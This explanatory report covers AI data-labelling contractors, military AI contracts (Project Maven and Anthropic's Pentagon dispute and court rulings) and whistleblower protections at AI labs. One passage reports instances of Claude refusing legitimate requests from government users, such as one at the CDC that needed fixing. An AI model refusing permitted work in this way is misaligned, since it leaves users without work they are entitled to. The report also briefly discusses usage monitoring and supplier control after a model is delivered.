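There is no public evidence that either departure made a model less safe. Two sources told Reuters that Google could leave quickly because of how labelling contracts work. A quick exit would give Scale's teams little time to explain their conventions to a successor. But Google had been adding other suppliers for more than a year, so some already knew its guidelines. Some workers may also have joined one of Scale's competitors and ended up labelling for the same lab again.

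### Why the client may never learn what workers know

At least two companies stand between Google and a rater at one of GlobalLogic's staffing firms. AWU-CWA and TechEquity counted at least seven such firms and suggest that GlobalLogic may have them bid against each other. Instructions pass down this chain and ratings pass back up, but workers have no obvious way to report doubts about an instruction. A contractor worried about losing the work also has little reason to tell its client that many labels were close calls.

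Confidentiality agreements make it risky for workers to bypass the contractor, even if the law gives them some protection for speaking out. Clients also have reasons to tell contractors as little as possible, as the Scale case shows. A worker may therefore rate individual answers for months without knowing which model produced them or what the ratings are for, and can't tell which observations the client would want to hear.

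Respondents to the survey had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and only 21% had stayed more than three. Contractors and clients could still interview workers when their contracts end, but no account of the GlobalLogic or xAI cuts mentions anyone doing so, and Lauzon had to ask why he had lost his job.

### What stored labels and automated raters can keep

The client keeps the labels, and these may contain most of what matters. OpenAI could keep training filters on Sama's labels after the contract ended. A careful client can also add each difficult case to the guidelines as an example, so the next team doesn't have to settle it again. A rater's knowledge of one model's behavior becomes less useful when the developer replaces that model.

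Developers can also have a language model do the rating, using the guidelines and past examples. The model works quickly, applies the same rules at any hour and doesn't suffer from reading descriptions of abuse. What Sama's workers went through is a strong argument for using automated raters wherever they are good enough.

A client can test whether a new team or model applies the old standard by having it relabel archived passages. The figures below are invented. Suppose the old team flagged 50 of 1,000 passages as sexual violence, and the new team also flags 50.

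| | New team flags | New team does not flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old team flagged | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Old team did not flag | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The teams agree on 940 passages, or 94%, which sounds excellent. But the new team has missed 30 of the 50 passages that the old team flagged. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for the matches that two teams would get by chance:

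κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two teams that each flagged 5% of passages at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

This test would show that the standard had shifted, but not which team was right about the 60 disputed passages. To work that out, the client needs the old team's reasons, either in writing or from someone who was there. An automated rater trained on the old labels may closely match those labels, including their mistakes. It will also have been trained on few or no examples of harms that appeared after the old team left.

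It is unclear how much of the work models have already taken over. In the 2025 survey, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and Goreja (2025) reports that some of the GlobalLogic raters feared they already had. Neither source shows that models have actually replaced these workers. No lab is known to publish what share of its ratings comes from models.

The evidence from 2025 shows more clearly that labs wanted different people. OpenAI used suppliers such as Mercor to find experts, and Reuters reported that a single specialist annotation could cost as much as $100. xAI replaced generalists with specialists. Specialists make sense for teaching a model medicine, but much safety labelling calls for ordinary judgement about language and people, which Sama's labeller used to recognise that the story was a hard case.

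People were still labelling data in 2026, and some of them were highly paid. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Meta moved thousands of employees to AI teams shortly before it cut about 10% of its workforce in May. Some said their new work included labelling data for Meta's model. Meta can question its own employees more easily than a subcontractor's staff, but only if they stay, and one of the reassigned employees asked in an internal chat whether they could swap places with someone Meta was laying off.

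## Military contracts: Google's Project Maven and Anthropic's Pentagon agreement

A large customer can influence what a laboratory builds and tests, whereas data workers have little say over how it uses their labels. A military contract for AI specifies the permitted uses, which gives the supplier a reason to test the model for them. If the contract rules out targeting, the supplier doesn't need to know how often the model mistakes a bus for an army lorry.

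Only staff with security clearances can see classified work, which also limits who can learn from the model's mistakes. Clearance is slow, and the US Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before allowing it to support classified projects. Revenue affects how firmly a supplier can insist on limits, especially if the customer can persuade or order other companies to stop buying from the supplier.

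### Google and Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video, because drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. Software would flag objects such as vehicles for a person to review. Google joined that year as a subcontractor, supplying image-recognition software and engineers to adapt it. The company said the work was for non-offensive purposes.

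Gizmodo made Google's role in Project Maven public in March 2018. Several thousand employees then signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned, according to Gizmodo. Google confirmed its work on Maven, so the dispute was mostly about what the work would lead to. Critics expected that software for finding objects in drone video would eventually help people choose targets.

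Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the contract was worth $9 million. The Intercept later published company emails that partly supported the critics. In them, Google's sales staff expected the revenue to grow from $15 million to as much as $250 million a year. Revenue on that scale would have given Google a much stronger reason to adapt its products to military needs.

In June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Days later, Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. The principles still allowed military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. They were hard to apply to software like Maven's, which can help a commander avoid civilians or find someone to attack.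 In October, Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

Maven continued after Google left the project, though The Intercept reported that the company taking over would still run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became a leading supplier, and Microsoft and Amazon also won Maven work. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. The system combines drone video with other intelligence and helps commanders select targets, which is where critics had said the project was heading.

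Google's engineers presumably knew which kinds of image their software misread. They had nine months to pass this knowledge on, and many other companies employed specialists in image recognition. Nobody has published error rates from before and after the handover, so we can't tell whether it made Maven less accurate.

In February 2025, less than seven years after excluding weapons from its AI work, Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Announcing the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that shared their values to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In July 2025 Google, xAI and Anthropic each received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had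 received one in June.

### What Anthropic agreed to and what it refused

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in her August 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The Defense Department now uses the name Department of War.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The July 2025 agreement ran for two years and was worth at most $100 million a year on average.

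These prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not change a model after delivering it, and Claude Gov's monitoring recorded risk scores for prompts but could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores, so it might never have found out if the department had broken the rules.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" in every contract for AI services.

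Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it and that a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI could do things existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. In an email to the department, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Some of that understanding is tacit, so the department could not get it just by reading the contract.

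### The government's response

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

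The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. In a memo supporting the decision, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations and had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a prohibition. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

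The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could control a model after delivery. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said they were "very close". The email makes it harder to believe that he considered Anthropic a likely saboteur, though he may still have thought its terms unworkable.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge their use in separate courts. The first law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic's openly stated restrictions did not meet that definition. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Her permanent injunction blocks this designation and related actions,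 but she noted that the department could choose another supplier.

The second law covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under this law on 25 September by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating its design. The majority thought the law did not require a bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference.

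The majority also pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. Lin had discussed one that occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The example shows that built-in refusals can interfere with legitimate work, but it is weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

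The courts disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which relies on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing military work, and the department kept negotiating after Amodei published a critical essay in January. It acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term. Lin gave more weight to what officials said, including Michael's complaint in the memo about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's refusal explains well why the department stopped buying Claude, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

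Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor.

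The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November. Until the court changes the result, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Other federal agencies may use Claude under the September ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

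### OpenAI's agreement and Kalinowski's resignation

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, hours after the government broke with Anthropic. Excerpts it published the next day allowed use for all lawful purposes but named limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, most of which referred to existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement.

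The table compares Anthropic's terms with those OpenAI made public. OpenAI did not publish the whole contract, so outsiders can't check whether other clauses weaken or strengthen the published terms.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's published terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable law |
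| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Supplier's control after delivery | None | Cloud access only, with OpenAI running its own safeguards |
| Supplier's staff | Respond to the department's requests and feedback | Engineers with clearances help with the deployment |

Anthropic's written prohibitions were broader, but OpenAI described more practical control over how its model ran. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban such weapons, so a limit tied to that policy may allow uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said its contract tied its limits to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes could not loosen those limits.

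In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI had just won work that Anthropic was losing, but his doubt is reasonable. A filter can block a request to guide a weapon, but it may not detect that a harmless-looking question is part of a mass-surveillance programme. OpenAI's arrangement also gives it more continuing control than Anthropic had, although the government cited fear of such control as one reason for excluding Anthropic.

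Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, announced her resignation on 7 March. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but she thought surveillance of Americans without court oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation needed more deliberation than OpenAI gave them. She called this a governance problem, because OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its safeguards.

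Her complaint about haste is well supported, since OpenAI changed the wording within days and Altman's admission is independent of her account. She did not show that the department planned either use, and her job gave her no obvious first-hand knowledge of its plans. OpenAI replied that the agreement offered a responsible way to support national security and ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kalinowski had joined in November 2024 to build hardware, so OpenAI probably lost little expertise in making language models safe for classified work. Other resignations in the year she left were over different issues, such as advertising and the race to build more capable systems.

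### Whether the use stopped or moved

When Google's contract ended, the drone-video work moved to other suppliers. Anthropic's Claude, however, remained in military systems during the phase-out. The Washington Post reported in March that Palantir's Maven Smart System used Claude to help plan strikes on Iran, so Anthropic's model had become part of the project that Google left. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in Iran after the talks collapsed.

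The department first told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days of 5 March, or by 1 September. Its deadline for ending all work involving Anthropic was 30 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain work, which did not rule out other uses. Earlier in the year, the government had discussed using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it.

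OpenAI could take over general tasks such as summarising intelligence, but nobody has shown that it or another supplier now provides the two uses Anthropic refused, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement. In February the Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in either. If that is true, Anthropic's exclusion changed the department's permitted uses of AI more than its actual uses. Outsiders can't easily verify this, because the relevant work is classified.

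Safeguards can also vary among the remaining suppliers. Axios reported in February that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon can run its own tests on Grok, but it may get less help from xAI in understanding unexpected results if the company's safety team is still as small as former employees described.

Replacing Claude also meant rebuilding some expertise. Before approving each new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers tested it on realistic prompts and compared its answers with earlier results and human responses. They can reuse many of those prompts on another model, but knowing Claude's weaknesses does little to help them predict where a different model will fail. Staff who had learned when to distrust Claude would have to learn this again for its replacement. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the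 change. No public account describes how much help the department accepted, or any failure that followed.

The president's order also affected work outside the military. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for America's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency had worked with Anthropic on detecting conversations in which someone seeks help with nuclear weapons. It is unclear from the ruling whether the orders covered that project. If they did, a dispute about military uses interrupted work that both sides considered important for safety.

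### Who should decide which uses to allow

The government's argument is strongest during an operation, when a commander needs to know whether a system will work and can't wait for a company to interpret a clause or approve an exception. Elected leaders, unlike company executives, answer to voters and courts for how the country fights. Hegseth called Anthropic's terms an attempt to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If every supplier set its own rules, officers might also have to remember which model they could use for which task.

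But the department has a good deal of say over what counts as "lawful". Its own lawyers interpret the law first, often in secret, and it can change its policy on autonomous weapons without a vote in Congress. Courts may not hear about a surveillance programme for years. Anthropic's concern that the law has fallen behind the technology applies even if every official complies.

Developers have a good case for setting limits based on what their models can do reliably. An aircraft manufacturer specifies a maximum speed because it knows when the wings may fail, and Anthropic made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Its objection to surveillance was mainly about democratic values, and its engineers have no special authority on that subject. They can still refuse to build something they consider wrong, as Google's employees did, and the Pentagon can then buy from someone else.

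After Maven, Google lost potential revenue, but the government did not forbid contractors to deal with it. Anthropic told the appeals court that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, though no court has confirmed that estimate. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion in its public share sale in November, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports, so the exclusion did not cut it off from investors. A smaller laboratory might not survive a similar ban, so it would have a stronger reason to accept whatever terms the department offered.

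Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their companies were competing for the same military work. They acted in a personal capacity, and their support did not commit either company to similar limits. Google had gone further by excluding weapons altogether in its principles, but it could remove that exclusion when it chose. A law passed by Congress would apply to every supplier and remain in force if contracts or company policies changed.

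## What departing staff may say: exit agreements and whistleblower law

What departing staff may say about an AI laboratory depends mostly on the contracts they signed and, since January 2026, partly on laws written for AI. Most who have spoken out had concerns rather than proof of a crime, and older whistleblower laws give them little protection. OpenAI's contracts are the best documented because the news site Vox obtained and published some of them.

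### How OpenAI tied silence to pay

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vested as they earned it over several years. People usually regard vested equity as their own. OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement. According to Vox's summary of 17 May 2024, reproduced in Willison (2024), the agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

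Employers often offer departing staff extra money in return for a promise not to criticise the company. Staff who refuse such an offer lose only the extra money, but OpenAI staff who refused risked losing pay they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called the threat "egregious and unusual".

Sam Altman replied the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. OpenAI may well never have carried out the threat, but a threat of this size can keep people quiet anyway.

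Vox then published company documents, including one signed by Altman and dated 10 April 2023 that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave it wide discretion over what former employees owned. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents as a sign that he did know. His signature proves only that he had the chance to read the terms, since executives sign many such papers unread. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* describes an internal message in which the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the provision dated from 2019, about five years earlier.

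OpenAI withdrew most of this within days. *OpenAI Fallout* quotes CNBC's report of a memo in which OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. The company also promised not to enforce their non-disparagement terms and to drop such terms from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for mutual clauses, in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, according to a statement in *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices*. Mutual clauses are most likely in exits that people negotiate individually, so the exception may have left some senior former staff bound by their non-disparagement terms.

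Former staff also remained bound by ordinary confidentiality agreements. Neowin reports that one former employee said the papers he signed when he joined still limited what he could say.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale of shares and other investments in the United States. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) reported that anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint accusing OpenAI of obstructing such reports. They followed the complaint with a seven-page letter to the SEC.

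The SEC complaint covered agreements that people signed on joining as well as on leaving. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reports allegations that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive government payments for successful whistleblowers. The agreements also allegedly made no exception for reporting securities violations. A consent rule would be a serious obstacle even if the company always agreed, because asking for consent would identify the whistleblower.

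OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. But a contract can conflict with a policy, and an employee who reads both may reasonably fear the contract more. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). The SEC is not known to have published a finding. Anyone with copies of the agreements could check most of the allegations against the text, so this complaint is far easier to test than a claim about a company's culture.

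### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, Right to Warn. They argued that, without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They said existing law did not help because it protects people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks they were worried about were not yet regulated (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

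The letter asked companies for four commitments, which AI for Less Suffering summarises:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
- They would set up a process for raising concerns that was verifiably anonymous.
- They would support a culture in which staff could take criticism to regulators and the public.
- They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

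The promise about confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept, because it leaves open who decides that a process has failed. If the board considers an employee's warning and rejects it, the employee may think the process has failed while the board thinks it has worked. However, the signatories ask companies to let staff raise concerns so long as they protect trade secrets, according to the text reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*.

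OpenAI told CNBC that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. These partly met the request for an anonymous process, but the committee included many of OpenAI's own directors, and the signatories also wanted concerns to reach regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI had already dropped most of its non-disparagement terms by then, but it did not promise to tolerate the publication of confidential information.

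### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reports that, in late January, only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to have done so. Others may have passed the threshold without announcing it, so employees may not be able to tell whether the law applies to their employer.

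The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives whistleblower protection to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would include a safety evaluator but probably not a pretraining researcher, as Jacob Coxon was for most of his career. The definition mentions neither contractors nor former employees.

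A covered employee may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) puts the threshold for such a risk at 50 lives endangered or $1 billion in damage. The danger does not have to be illegal, so the law addresses the Right to Warn signatories' main complaint, but only for the largest harms. Neither Zoë Hitzig's warning about manipulative advertising nor the images that Grok made of undressed women would meet the threshold.

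The employee can tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law doesn't protect a warning to a journalist or a post on X. It also bars developers from making or enforcing a contract that blocks the protected reports. An exit agreement like OpenAI's could no longer stop a safety evaluator from going to the attorney general, though it might still stop her from writing a critical article. If she reported after leaving, she could argue that the ban on such contracts still protected her because she was a covered employee when she signed. No court is known to have decided this.

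Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the act requires the largest developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticized the act as a whole but welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell staff their rights. The channel also creates dated records that could later corroborate a former employee's claim that the company knew about a risk.

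Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. SB 53 shifts part of the burden of proof to the developer. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway.

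### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect many more people, but Congress has not passed it. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Grassley, introduced it in May 2025 (US Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill expressly covers former employees and independent contractors as well as current ones, and does not limit protection to safety staff (US Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

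The bill protects people who report security weaknesses that could let outsiders, including foreign governments, steal AI technology. It also protects people who report an "AI violation", which includes breaking federal law and, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), failing to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. The wording about dangers could cover a risk that no law forbids. Luskin adds in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that people acting in good faith would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law.

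Under the bill, staff could take concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with double the lost pay. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, points out that the bill would not protect staff who go public, even when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. AIWI also notes that, unlike the SEC's rule, the bill has no general ban on agreements that discourage reporting. A company could therefore keep an intimidating clause in its contracts, and staff who did not know their rights might obey it.

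Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block by objecting. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, possibly including this one. The bill was still pending in early November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which won't necessarily hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties.

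Congress could also weaken California's law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state safety laws for the most capable models with federal rules. It is unclear whether the bill would also replace SB 53's whistleblower rules, which are part of California's labour code. Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* cites a Politico report that one of the bill's two authors was redrafting it to replace only weaker state laws.

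### The European Union's rules

The EU already had a general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the directive to breaches of the Act. The protection against retaliation has applied since 2 August 2026. Each member state implements the directive through its own laws, so details vary.

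The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, staff of contractors and suppliers, and former workers. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that their report is true and concerns a breach, which can include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. Someone who turns out to be wrong can still be protected. The directive also prevents employers from using a contract to waive these rights, and an employer who has punished a whistleblower must prove that it had a different reason.

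A whistleblower can report inside the company or to a public authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, runs a confidential online channel. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the office's deadlines: seven working days to confirm receipt, 14 to say whether it can handle the case, and normally three months to report on what it has done. The directive also protects whistleblowers who go to the press, but usually only if the authorities have failed to act in time or the whistleblower reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public.

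The AI Office can check what former staff tell it. Since August it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A former employee with no documents can therefore give the office a date and the name of a test, and the office can request the results.

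AIWI notes that the channel accepts reports about any activity that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, as well as breaches of the AI Act. The legal protection covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office in confidence, but probably can't rely on the directive if her employer finds out and dismisses her.

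### An evaluator whose contract lapses

Suppose a laboratory hires a testing firm, and one of the firm's employees finds that a new model reliably helps novices make a dangerous pathogen. She reports this to the laboratory, which releases the model without further safeguards. The release breaks no American law and none of the laboratory's published promises. Her contract ends three months later, and she wants to warn someone.

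| | SB 53 | Federal bill, if passed | EU rules, if her contract is under EU law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would it cover her? | Probably not, because the testing firm employs her and the developer doesn't | Yes, as a former employee | Yes, as a contractor's former employee |
| Would it cover this risk? | Yes, if it could reach the catastrophic threshold | Probably, as a failure to respond to a specific danger | Only if she reasonably believes it involves a breach of the AI Act |
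| Whom could she tell? | The attorney general or a federal authority, if it covered her | Congress or the Justice Department | The AI Office or a national authority; the press in limited cases |

SB 53 therefore covers the danger she found but probably does not protect her right to report it. If the laboratory had employed her directly to do the same tests, she would have been a covered employee until she left. This is odd, because laboratories use outside evaluators partly for their independence.

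The federal bill would protect her from the testing firm more clearly than from the laboratory. The House version, reproduced on Congress.wiki, defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. The laboratory paid the firm, which paid her. If the laboratory told the firm never to assign her to its models again, a lawyer could argue that this was indirect retaliation, but she could not be sure of winning.

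The EU's whistleblower directive may protect an employee who reports a risky release even if the release breaks no law in California. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the release may breach the act if the developer also offers the model in Europe. If the developer had done everything the act requires and the risk remained, the directive would probably not protect the employee.

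Letting a contract lapse is also an easy way to retaliate, because nobody has to give a reason for it. The directive expressly lists failure to renew a temporary contract as a possible form of retaliation, but under either American text she would have to argue that it counted as one. If she first spoke up after the lapse, she would have no job left to lose, and would worry more about being sued for breach of confidentiality or being turned down by other firms.

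In the United States, she might also be able to report the laboratory to the SEC if it had sold shares while misleading investors about the risk. The SEC's rule doesn't depend on who employed her. But a dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation.

### What a leaver's silence shows

Someone who leaves without comment may be content or unable to speak publicly. Windows Central's *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices* links the silence of people who left OpenAI in May 2024 to the company's exit agreements. That is plausible for some, but others may have had nothing to add.

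Exit agreements can make a departing employee's silence much less informative. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 100 leavers have a serious safety concern. If all are free to talk and half of the 20 speak out, 10 of the 90 who stay silent, or 11%, are worried. If an agreement deters all but one of the 20 from speaking, 19 of the 99 who stay silent, or 19%, are worried. A leaver's silence therefore lowers the chance that they have a serious concern from 20% to 11% when they are free to talk, but only to 19% under the agreement.

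Readers need to know whether a contract limits what a former employee can say, but they could not tell with OpenAI's agreement because it forbade people to mention it. If former employees say publicly that they are under no such obligation, as at least one from OpenAI has done, readers can learn more from their later silence. A company could make this clear for all its former staff by publishing its standard exit agreement.

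Confidentiality agreements also affect what departing staff say when they do speak. They can usually say that AI is dangerous without breaking the agreement, but may not be able to name the test that failed or the manager who ignored it. The public record therefore contains too few dated events and too many forecasts and general complaints, which are the hardest claims to check. Mrinank Sharma's letter may be an example of this effect. People who can afford a lawsuit or the loss of their shares are also more likely to speak than data workers, who often can't.

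Fear of losing a job has a similar effect on people who stay. Of the 13 signatories of the Right to Warn letter, the four who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names.

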